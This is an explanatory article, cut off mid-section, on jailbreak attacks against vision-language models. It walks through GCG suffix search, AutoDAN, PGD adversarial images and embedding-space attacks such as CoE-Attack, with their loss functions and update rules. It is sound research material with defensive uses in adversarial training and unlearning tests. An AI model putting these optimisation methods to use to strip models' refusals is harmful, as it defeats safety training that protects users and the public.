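# Embedding-space jailbreak attacks on vision-language models

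## What is an embedding attack on a vision-language model?

An embedding attack is a way to get a language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker leaves the request's wording unchanged and inserts a few vectors next to it. These vectors are lists of numbers of the kind the model computes with internally, and the attacker optimises them until a compliant answer becomes likely. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) developed the method on text-only models. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) developed a version for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text.

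A common VLM design converts text and images into vectors in a single sequence, which is the only input the language model receives. An embedding attack exploits this design by writing vectors directly into the sequence, so the attacker doesn't need to supply text or images.

### From a request to a sequence of vectors

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open family of models, is a convenient example for following the process. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in April, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, the version that matters most here, that October. LLaVA-1.5 is old now, but researchers still use it. For example, *Moving Beyond Diversity* (2026), a study of how to discard superfluous image vectors, includes it among its test models.

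LLaVA-1.5 has three parts. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match images with their captions. A small network called the projector converts CLIP's output into input for the language model, Vicuna, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen table and types "Explain how to do X", where X is something the model should not help with. A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding. In the 13-billion-parameter model, each row holds 5,120 numbers, according to the architecture description in *X-LLaVA* (Shin, Lim and colleagues, 2024). The vocabulary has 32,000 entries, to which Shin and colleagues added 7,478, for a total of 39,478. If the tokenizer splits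 the request into five tokens, the text becomes five vectors of 5,120 numbers each.

The photograph takes a longer route. The model resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and computes 1,024 numbers for every patch. The projector stretches each of these lists to 5,120 numbers. Out come 576 vectors, exactly as wide as the token embeddings, and the model joins the two sets end to end. In the notation of Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, the input is

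$$X = [E_A; E_T] \in \mathbb{R}^{(N+M)\times d}$$

where $E_A$ holds the $N = 576$ image vectors, $E_T$ holds the $M$ text vectors, and $d = 5{,}120$. The formula leaves out one detail. As *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) points out, LLaVA-1.5 puts its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) in front of the image and the user's text behind it. The language model passes the whole sequence through its layers and produces an answer one token at a time.

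So the image of a kitchen table takes up 576 positions, and the question about X takes up five. The ratio varies a good deal between models. Yin and colleagues report 64 image vectors for the smaller MiniGPT-4, also from 2023. InternVL3.5-14B, from 2025, uses 256 for a single view because it merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT uses 2,880 for a 672 × 672 image, and the number for a recent Qwen-VL model depends on the image's size and shape.

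Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages to connect an image encoder to Vicuna, a language model that had only ever processed text. In the first stage, they froze the encoder and Vicuna and trained only the projector, on about 595,000 captioned images, so that Vicuna would reproduce an image's caption when given the projected vectors as input. In the second stage, they trained the projector and Vicuna together on conversations about images. The first stage amounted to a search for input vectors that would make an existing language model respond in the desired way. An embedding attack is a similar search, but for vectors that elicit harmful responses.

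### Why an optimised vector need not match any word

The embedding matrix has 32,000 rows, each a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. Ordinary text can only produce vectors at these points. But after the lookup, the language model only does arithmetic on real numbers, and it can do the same arithmetic on a vector that lies between the points or far from all of them.

An attacker starts from some vector and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change would most increase the probability of the answer they want, then moves the vector a step in that direction. The new vector is almost certainly not a row of the embedding table, and it doesn't have to be unless the attacker adds that constraint. Schwinn and colleagues deliberately left it out, and did not even limit how large the numbers could grow, because they wanted to find the model's worst behaviour. Eight free vectors give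 the attacker 40,960 numbers to adjust by any amount, whereas eight positions filled with text allow 32,000⁸ combinations, roughly 10³⁶, with no way to move gradually from one to another.

A model can compute with a vector that matches no word, but that does not guarantee sensible output. Image vectors are better evidence that such vectors can produce sensible output, since they do not match words either. Neo and colleagues describe them as soft prompts, which are sequences of freely learned vectors that a model receives in place of ordinary tokens. The vocabulary entry closest to an image vector has no evident connection with the picture. Image vectors also tend to be much larger in magnitude than token embeddings.

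LLaVA-1.5's language model evidently draws detailed information from image vectors that stand for no word. Neo and colleagues took photographs that each contained one small target object, and replaced the vectors at the object's position and the adjacent positions (33 of the 576, on average) with an average vector. The model then failed to name the object in 72% of the cases where it had previously named it in its description. When they instead replaced the few vectors of unusually large magnitude, which some researchers had suspected of summarising the whole image, the model failed in 5% of cases.

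The experiment shows that a vector can have a precise effect without resembling a word, so an optimiser might find vectors with other precise effects. But a projector had learned to produce the vectors in this experiment, and a vector picked at random would most likely add noise.

An optimised vector does not have to match any image patch either. The projector starts from 1,024 numbers per patch, so its possible outputs form a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions inside the 5,120-dimensional space. Nearly every point in the space lies off that surface, so no photograph can produce it.

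### Refusals, jailbreaks and the counting of successes

Developers train models to decline requests like the one about X. Yin and colleagues describe two usual methods for VLMs. One is fine-tuning on examples that pair a harmful input with a safe response. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rated highly. Both make a refusal the likely continuation, but they don't necessarily erase what the model learned about X earlier. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give the harmful answer despite this training.

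In the embedding version, the language model receives

$$[P^h;\; E(x);\; P^t]$$

where $E(x)$ is the untouched embedding of the request, $P^h$ is a block of optimised vectors in front of it (the prefix perturbation) and $P^t$ a block behind it (the suffix perturbation). Schwinn and colleagues used only a suffix. Yin and colleagues use both in their Contrastive Embedding Attack, or CoE-Attack, with eight vectors in each block. There is no photograph in the input during this attack. The eight prefix vectors occupy the place where the 576 image vectors would have gone, and the vision encoder plays no part. What comes under attack is the language model inside the VLM, which in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 accounts for more than 95% of the parameters.

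Yin and colleagues justify the prefix by saying that the image comes before the text in all such models. This is a little too strong, because Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA with the image randomly placed before or after the first question, but it does hold for LLaVA-1.5's usual prompt. In a language model of this kind, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Both a prefix and a suffix therefore feed into the answer, but only the prefix can alter how the model processes the request, because the suffix comes after the request.

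An individual attack fits the vectors to a single request. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works for many requests, typically by minimising the average loss over a training list, and the real test is whether it works on requests outside that list. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model for which it was not optimised. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model therefore optimises the attack on a similar model and hopes that it transfers. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this strategy in its survey.

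Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully. The choice of judge can change the rate. One of the measures that Schwinn and colleagues use searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success if it finds none. Yin and colleagues use the language model GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, with instructions not to count an answer that merely promises to help without giving any harmful substance. If an answer says "Sure, here is how to do X" and then trails off into gibberish, the phrase search counts it as a success, but GPT-4 Turbo should not. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add a classifier that scores answers for toxicity, though in their experience it often misses subtler toxicity.

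Schwinn and colleagues also report a cumulative success rate, under which a request counts as broken if any one of several attempts succeeded. This is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, but it isn't comparable to a success rate for single attempts.

### Characters, pixels or embeddings

An attacker can interfere at three points between the user's input and the language model. These points differ in what the attacker can change and what the attack produces.

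The attacker can change the text of the request. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a string of real tokens to append to the request. Each position has 32,000 possible tokens, so the search has to swap tokens and check the result. It produces text, often strange-looking, that anyone can paste into any chat window.

Attackers can also change an image's pixels to make an adversarial image. A 336 × 336 colour image has 338,688 adjustable values, which vary finely enough for gradient methods to work well. But each optimisation step has to run the image through the vision encoder and then run the resulting 576 vectors through the language model. The result is an image file that anyone can upload.

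Working on the embeddings skips both the tokenizer and the encoder. Yin and colleagues measured how much time this saves on LLaVA-1.5-13B within their own training procedure, where each round includes an attack and a correction of the model. A round took 264 seconds when they optimised an image in the front position and 39 seconds when they optimised eight vectors there. They attribute the gap to the number of image vectors, which must go through the model again at every step of the attack. However, the attack on embeddings produces a block of numbers that is neither text nor a picture, and most interfaces don't accept such input.

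### Who can mount the attack

An attacker needs gradients to find the vectors and a way to feed them into the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has access to its weights and gradients, called white-box access, and can run it on their own machine, supplying vectors where it would normally look up tokens. Customers of a closed chatbot can do neither, because they submit only text and image files, which the service converts itself. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present the attack as a threat specific to open models, which people can run on consumer hardware without going through a provider's interface.

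vLLM, a widely used program for running models on a server, is an intermediate case because it can accept ready-made embeddings from a client and insert them anywhere relative to the text in a message. The operator must enable this feature, and vLLM's documentation advises doing so only for trusted users because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server. The warning does not mention jailbreaks. In principle, a client could optimise compatible embeddings on their own copy of the same open model and send them to a server with this feature enabled.

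Somebody who already has a model's weights could instead fine-tune its refusals away, as other researchers had shown before Schwinn and colleagues' work. Schwinn and colleagues argue that their attack takes less compute than fine-tuning, is at least as successful, and requires no collection of harmful examples. For a malicious user, the attack is therefore more a convenience than a new capability. Much of the interest in embedding attacks comes from their uses for defenders.

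One such use is testing a model before release. Because the attacker can choose any vector, the attack can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. Schwinn and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 2, a text-only model from 2023, that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of their 55 questions about the books correctly, and the altered one answered 3.6%. Under their best embedding attack, the altered model answered 30.9%, so the forgetting had been shallow. But that last figure is cumulative across attempts, and sampling 100 random answers to each question without any attack recovered 27.8%, so most of the recovery on this test came from repeated attempts.

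The other use is to make training examples. In adversarial training, developers attack a model, train it to withstand the attack, and then attack the new version. Each round needs a new attack, so it helps that optimising a few vectors takes little compute. Yin and colleagues designed CoE-Attack for this purpose, as one half of a defence called SafeMLLM. Each round first optimises the two blocks of vectors against the current model, then trains the model to refuse when they are present. The training also includes some harmless questions about images so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

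## How do text-suffix and image attacks work?

CoE-Attack uses two blocks of vectors to imitate two older attacks. The block after the request imitates a text suffix of the kind GCG finds, and the block before it imitates an adversarial image. Yin and colleagues considered optimising a real suffix and a real image together, but decided against it partly because it would take too much computation. Both attacks need a lot of computation because of the way they search.

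### The opening of the answer as a target

An optimiser needs a number to improve, and "the model answers harmfully" doesn't supply one. GCG uses the probability that the answer opens with an agreement, such as "Sure, here is how to do X". Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, where they introduced GCG, define the loss as the negative logarithm of that probability:

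$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $y_1, \ldots, y_H$ are the tokens of the desired opening. A lower loss means a more probable opening. Because each token of an answer depends on the tokens before it, a model that has begun by agreeing will probably go on to comply, and the attack relies on this.

Zou and colleagues use a target that repeats the request. If the target were only the word "Sure", the optimiser could succeed with a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. They decided against using a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and the model might be unlikely to produce the one they picked. A complete answer would also fit only one request.

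### How GCG searches for a suffix

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of such a suffix. Ideally, the attacker would try them all and keep the best, but each trial requires a forward pass, which means running the model on the altered input to compute the loss. GCG instead uses gradients to choose which changes to try.

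Gradients require numerical inputs, so GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. The attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each one-hot vector in the suffix, which gives a score for every vocabulary token at every position.

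For each position, GCG uses the scores to shortlist the 256 tokens predicted to lower the loss most. That makes 5,120 possible swaps across the 20 positions. GCG picks 512 of them at random, runs the model on each altered suffix, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It then computes new gradients and repeats the process, 500 times in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

The scores are only approximate. If $E_a$ is the embedding of the current token, $E_b$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position, the predicted change in the loss is

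$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (E_b - E_a) \cdot g$$

This prediction assumes that the slope at the current token stays the same all the way to the replacement. A gradient is reliable only for small movements, but a swap jumps from one point in the embedding space to another. The slope can change along the way, so a swap predicted to lower the loss may raise it. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make the shortlist and chooses the swap by the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with an estimate that takes less compute, which a separate predictor makes from the model's internal activations. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because GCG still checks the candidates.

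Embedding attacks and GCG both use the gradient $g$, but GCG must choose rows of the embedding matrix, and there may be no nearby row in a useful direction.

A GCG run with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step evaluates 256,000 altered suffixes. Each step changes at most one token. According to Zou and colleagues, the forward passes that evaluate these suffixes take up by far the largest part of the computation.

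The search method greatly affects how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that closely resembles GCG, chooses one position in advance at each step and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates and tested whether they could make a model output exact harmful strings. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%. PEZ and GBDA, which search through a continuous approximation of text, didn't succeed for any of the strings on either model. These are text-only models from 2023, but the results show that access to gradients isn't enough to find a successful attack when the result has to be text.

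GCG can also produce a universal suffix by adding up the gradients and losses for several requests. It starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

A suffix must also turn back into the same tokens after it is converted to text. GCG optimises a sequence of token numbers, but a user sends text, which the tokenizer may split differently. *Speedbumps* (2026), which uses GCG's search to interfere with a technique for speeding up text generation, discards every candidate whose tokens change in this way. Embedding attacks avoid this problem because they never produce text.

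### AutoDAN's search for readable text

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. A defender can compute an input's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, and block the input if its perplexity is unusually high. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to find jailbreaks that would pass such a filter.

AutoDAN keeps GCG's loss but replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of candidate prompts and combines the better ones. A language model creates the first population by rewording a jailbreak prompt that a person wrote. AutoDAN scores each prompt by the probability of the affirmative target. The best prompts go into the next round unchanged. AutoDAN draws parents from the rest, favouring those with higher scores. It then exchanges sentences between the parents and has the language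 model reword some of the results.

AutoDAN also searches over individual words. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, combines this with the word's score from the previous round, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the highest-scoring words. Liu and colleagues found that a simpler version without this word-level search stopped improving early. The full version continues until the model's answer contains no stock refusal phrase or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

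Liu and colleagues justify the change of method by arguing that the words of a jailbreak prompt have no direct correlation with the gradient. GCG's results suggest this claim is too strong, since its gradients are good enough to make a useful shortlist. A better argument for AutoDAN is that GCG's loss does not favour readable text. AutoDAN stays close to readable text because it starts with a readable prompt and makes changes that mostly preserve the meaning, but it needs a person to have already written a prompt worth improving.

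### Optimising an image

With an image, the attacker can follow the gradient much more directly. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues and describes as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. For a jailbreak, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t))\big)$$

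The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to lower the loss. PGD moves each value in that direction by the same small amount $\alpha$. If a value leaves the allowed range, the projection $\Pi$ then moves it to the nearest allowed value.

How much the attacker can change the pixel values depends on the attacker's aim. If the image can look like anything, the values only need to stay between 0 and 255. If it should still look like a particular photograph, the attacker also limits how far each value may move from the original, for instance to 16 of the 256 levels.

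ImgJP, short for "image jailbreaking prompt", combines PGD with the same kind of target as GCG. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, paired each harmful request with an affirmative opening and optimised one image to make all the openings more probable:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{i} \log p(a_i \mid q_i, x), \qquad x \in [0, 255]^d$$

Here, $q_i$ is a request, $a_i$ its affirmative opening, and $d$ the number of pixel values. Niu and colleagues report that 25 requests were enough for the image to generalise to 300 others. They also found that the attack succeeded more often as the openings became more probable, which supports using openings as the target. A second version of the attack finds a small change to add to an existing photograph. It can search for one change that works on many photographs by summing the objective over all of them.

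A few months before ImgJP, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, had tried a target that did not involve requests at all. Their method, which Yin and colleagues call the Visual Adversarial Attack, optimises an image to raise the probability of 66 derogatory sentences:

$$\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

Here, $y_i$ is one of the sentences. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of PGD, starting from either random noise or a photograph of a panda. They then paired the finished image with harmful requests that they had not used in the optimisation.

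The sentences insulted two groups and humanity in general, but the image also made models more likely to comply with unrelated requests, including one for instructions for a murder. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input instead of its weights. They suggest that the 66 sentences serve as examples of a harmful mode of behaviour and that the image moves the model into that mode. The generalisation is well supported, since they observed it on three VLMs from 2023. Their explanation is more speculative, because evidence of a broad effect does not show what changed inside the model.

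### Why pixels are easier to optimise than tokens

A suffix of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000³² possible values, or about 10¹⁴⁴. A 336 × 336 colour image has 338,688 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁸¹⁵⁶⁴² different images. Qi and colleagues made a similar comparison for a smaller image and a smaller vocabulary, and also found far more possible images than texts.

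The larger number gives an image attack far more possible solutions, but does not by itself make them easier to find. Finding them is easier because similar images usually produce similar losses. If PGD raises one red value from 120 to 121, the loss barely changes, and the gradient predicts the change well. PGD can therefore adjust all 338,688 values at once, which usually lowers the loss. Pixels in an image file are discrete too, but their levels are close together, and rounding moves a value by at most half a level. Tokens have no such order, so the next entry in the vocabulary may be an unrelated word.

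Qi and colleagues compared the computation needed for the image attack with that for a similar text attack. The version of MiniGPT-4 they used turns an image into 32 vectors, so they optimised 32 text tokens in its place. They kept the same 66 sentences and the same number of steps, and searched for the tokens with AutoPrompt's algorithm. The text attack took roughly 12 times as much computation as the image attack. That ratio depends on the number of candidates tested at each step, so it doesn't apply directly to GCG.

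On LLaVA-1.5, each step of GCG takes much more computation than a step of an image attack. Suppose the request and the surrounding template fill 40 positions. A 20-token suffix brings the total to 60, and GCG runs the model on 512 versions of the suffix, so each step processes about 30,000 positions. An image attack processes 616 positions, 576 of them for the image, once forwards to compute the loss and once backwards to compute the gradient. This rough count ignores shortcuts such as reusing the computation for the unchanged request, but the gap is large.

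The image attack still requires computation that an embedding attack avoids. The gradient must pass back through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder to reach the pixels, and the image vectors make the input long. With the same request, CoE-Attack's 16 vectors bring the total to only 56 positions. CoE-Attack can therefore take gradient steps, as an image attack does, on an input as short as a suffix attack's.

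### Suffix attacks in 2025 and 2026

GCG now has more than 30 descendants, according to *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack design. Some still swap tokens but choose the swaps better, some search through a continuous approximation of text, and some don't use gradients. Others move the tokens or make them more readable. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) considers placing GCG's optimised tokens before the request as well as after it. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates text by gradual refinement, to keep the result coherent. It reports success on 88% of 98 requests against Llama-3-8B and 98% against Mistral-7B, so an attack can now produce readable text without a handwritten starting point or a low success rate.

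There is some evidence that the original GCG works less well against newer and larger models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-4o as the judge. They attribute the decline to model size, but the three models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. They also ran only 20,000 evaluations (100 candidates per step for 200 steps), less than a tenth as many as Zou and colleagues. A larger search might have done better against GPT-OSS-20B.

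*Claudini* suggests that better algorithms can narrow the gap. It gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of existing attacks and had them write and test new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests not used in the optimisation, the strongest existing method got the classifier to pass 48%, and the agents' best method got it to pass 80%. These figures do not contradict Tan and colleagues' 4%, because getting a classifier to pass a request is a different task from getting a model to answer it. However, they show that a low success rate with standard GCG is weak evidence that a model is safe.

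The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library but 2.12 when it started from GCG alone, although it could search the internet in both cases. Much of the progress therefore came from earlier work by human researchers, which agents can now combine quickly.

### Image attacks in 2025 and 2026

Image attacks increasingly change the text as well. In *JPS*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that many attacks avoid a refusal but don't get what the attacker asked for. They use the image to prevent the refusal and a separate text prompt, refined by several cooperating language models, to steer the answer towards the request. UltraBreak, from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead changes the objective to reward answers close in meaning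 to the target, so that the image depends less on one model.

*DIVA* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses PGD and the affirmative target, but on a new kind of VLM that starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several rounds, using the image in every round. It optimises the image against partly masked versions of the affirmative opening, so that the attack works at different stages of filling in the answer. It also moves the harmful content of the request from the text to the image.

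Song and colleagues' attack raised the success rate on LLaDA2.0-Uni from 23.1% to 69.1%. On LLaDA-V, it raised the rate only from 54.0% to 58.8%, because the model already complied with more than half of the harmful requests without an attack. They argue that such models are especially exposed because an ordinary VLM uses the image only at the start of its answer. This overstates the difference, since a model such as LLaVA-1.5 computes the image vectors only once but can still use them for every new token.

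## How are the vectors before and after the request optimised?

An embedding attack minimises the same kind of loss as GCG, but takes gradient steps as an image attack does. The simpler version, by Schwinn and colleagues, optimises one block of vectors after the request. CoE-Attack adds another block before the request and a second term to the loss.

### One block after the request

Suppose the request is again "Explain how to do X". The attacker picks an affirmative target $y$, such as "Sure, here is how to do X", and places a block of vectors $e_{adv}$ after the request's embeddings $e$. The model $F$ processes the combined sequence, and the attacker computes the same loss $\mathcal{L}$ as in GCG, also called the cross-entropy loss. Each step then changes the block as follows:

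$$e_{adv}^{t+1} = e_{adv}^{t} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(F(e \,\|\, e_{adv}^{t}),\, y)\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ joins the two sequences, $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which Schwinn and colleagues set to 0.001. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the block changes.

The sign function keeps the direction of each part of the gradient and discards its size. Suppose the gradient for three numbers in the block is 0.8, −0.002 and 0.05. Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 would change the numbers by −0.0008, +0.000002 and −0.00005, so the second would hardly move. The signed version changes them by −0.001, +0.001 and −0.001. Schwinn and colleagues compared the signed version with four alternatives: ordinary gradient descent, a version scaled by the gradient's length, a version with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step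 size for each number. They found the signed steps the most stable and used them in all their experiments.

Each step updates every vector in the block, whereas GCG changes at most one token per step. In Llama-2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so one step adjusts 81,920 numbers in a block of 20 vectors. The step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, with no candidates to test afterwards.

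Schwinn and colleagues tried blocks of 1, 5 and 20 vectors. They found that the starting point made little difference and began with the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks, as Zou and colleagues had done for GCG. In the experiments on harmful requests, they ran 200 steps and checked the model's answer every ten steps.

Unlike PGD, this update does not project the vectors back into an allowed range, but 200 steps of 0.001 can move each number in the vectors at most 0.2 from its starting value. Schwinn and colleagues did not investigate whether a more robust model forces the attacker to move the vectors further, and they leave this question for later work.

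### Why the request's own embeddings stay fixed

The attacker could also optimise the vectors that represent the request, which would provide more numbers to adjust. Schwinn and colleagues avoid this because the attack might overfit, making the target opening very probable but degrading the text that follows.

Keeping the vectors for "X" fixed also keeps the information about what the attacker wants in the input. If those vectors can change, the model may no longer receive a request about X. It could still produce the target sentence, since the optimisation targets exactly that sentence, but the rest of the answer might be about something else.

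Schwinn and colleagues report no experiment that compares attacks with and without changes to the request. But their test on the Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books suggests that an attack with more values to optimise can do worse. With individual attacks and ordinary decoding, one vector recovered the answers to 20.0% of the 55 questions, and 20 vectors recovered 14.5%. With universal attacks, one vector recovered 25.5% and 20 vectors recovered 16.4%. The differences are only three and five questions, so their exact sizes mean little. The universal attacks did better at both lengths, which is also consistent with overfitting, because a block of vectors optimised for many questions can't adapt closely to any one of them.

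For a universal attack, the update rule stays the same and the loss becomes an average over $N$ requests:

$$\min_{e_{adv}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(e^i \,\|\, e_{adv}),\, y^i\big)$$

Averaging the gradients across requests favours changes to the block that help with most of them, because the gradients partly cancel when a change helps with one request and hurts with another. But when Schwinn and colleagues tested universal attacks on new requests, the block from the last optimisation step was less successful than blocks from earlier steps. An attacker may therefore do better by keeping several versions of the block than by keeping only the one with the lowest training loss.

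### Two blocks around four requests

Yin and colleagues designed CoE-Attack because they thought an attack on only one kind of input might be weak against a model that takes both text and images. Each round of training begins with four harmful requests from a set of 100 that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated and people checked. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo writes a short refusal and a short affirmative opening that makes clear a harmful answer will follow. Yin and colleagues ask for varied wording and sentence structure so that the vectors aren't optimised for one stock phrase.

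The attack then creates two matrices:

$$P_0^h \in \mathbb{R}^{K \times C}, \qquad P_0^t \in \mathbb{R}^{K \times C}$$

$P_0^h$ and $P_0^t$ are the starting values of the blocks before and after the request, and the subscript counts optimisation steps. Both matrices start as randomly chosen word embeddings. Each block has $K$ vectors, and $C$ is the width of an embedding, which is 5,120 in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

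All four requests share the same two blocks, which makes CoE-Attack a universal attack on a very small scale. The blocks only have to work on those four requests for one round. In the next round, Yin and colleagues draw new requests and start again from new word embeddings. This suits training, where the attack has to find the current model's weaknesses quickly. CoE-Attack does not optimise the blocks to work on thousands of unseen requests, though such blocks would be more useful to an attacker.

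### A second term in the loss

The first term in CoE-Attack's loss is the familiar one. If $x_n$ is a request and $c_n$ its affirmative opening, the target loss is

$$L_{adv}^{target} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)$$

with $N = 4$.

Yin and colleagues add a second term to make refusal less probable, because making an opening such as "Sure" more probable doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Suppose an attack raises the probability of "Sure" as the first word from 0.1% to 30%, while "Sorry" remains at 50%. The first term of the loss has fallen a great deal, but a model that always picks the most probable word will still refuse.

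The obvious way is to add $\log p(r_n)$ to the loss, where $r_n$ is the refusal that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for the request. Minimising the sum would then directly lower the refusal's probability. Yin and colleagues decided against this because it could be too strong and leave the model producing meaningless text. They use a contrastive loss instead, which compares the two responses:

$$L_{adv}^{contra} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big[\log p(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) - \log p(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)\big]$$

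The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Applied to a difference between two log-probabilities, it has a simple meaning:

$$\sigma\big[\log p(c) - \log p(r)\big] = \frac{p(c)}{p(c) + p(r)}$$

The contrastive loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the affirmative opening if the refusal were the only alternative. The loss is large when the refusal is more likely and close to zero when the opening is much more likely.

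For example, suppose that the log-probability is −20 for the affirmative opening and −15 for the refusal. These numbers look extreme because they describe whole sentences. If the opening has 12 tokens, −20 corresponds to an average probability of about 19% per token. The difference between the two responses is −5, so the affirmative opening would win 0.7% of the time in a two-way choice. The contrastive loss is

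$$-\log \sigma(-5) = \log(1 + e^{5}) \approx 5.01$$

Now suppose that the attack raises the opening's log-probability to −12 and leaves the refusal at −15. The difference is 3, the opening would win 95.3% of the time, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(3) = \log(1 + e^{-3}) \approx 0.05$$

The contrastive term has almost vanished, although the refusal is exactly as probable as before.

### Why the pressure on the refusal fades

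The derivative of the loss shows how strongly the attack tries to change the refusal's probability. Write $d = \log p(c) - \log p(r)$ for one request. Its contrastive loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, and its derivative with respect to the refusal's log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \log p(r)} \log(1 + e^{-d}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d}}$$

When the derivative is positive, gradient descent lowers the refusal's probability. If the attack minimised $\log p(r)$ directly, the derivative would always be 1. The table compares the two derivatives for several invented pairs of log-probabilities.

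| Affirmative opening | Refusal | Contrastive loss | Pressure on the refusal, contrastive loss | Pressure on the refusal, direct minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −15 | 5.01 | 0.993 | 1 |
| −15 | −15 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 1 |
| −12 | −15 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 1 |
| −12 | −25 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 1 |

When the model strongly prefers to refuse, the contrastive loss and direct minimisation push almost equally hard. Once the affirmative opening is three units ahead, the contrastive loss pushes about 1/21 as hard as direct minimisation. How far the vectors move also depends on how much they affect the refusal's probability, but that factor is the same under both methods.

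Directly minimising the refusal's log-probability has no end point, because a log-probability can be at most 0 but has no lower limit. Raising the opening's log-probability from −12 to 0, which would make the opening certain, lowers the target loss by 12. Pushing the refusal's from −15 to −100 would lower a direct penalty by 85. The optimiser could therefore reduce the loss more by making one particular refusal extremely improbable than by making the model comply. This could produce nonsense, since a model that is about to output random word fragments gives a very low probability to any well-formed sentence, including the refusal.

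Yin and colleagues' ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, do not test direct minimisation. The derivative supports their reasoning, but it would take an experiment to show how often direct minimisation produces nonsense.

### How the two terms work together

CoE-Attack minimises a weighted sum:

$$L_{adv} = L_{adv}^{target} + \lambda \cdot L_{adv}^{contra}$$

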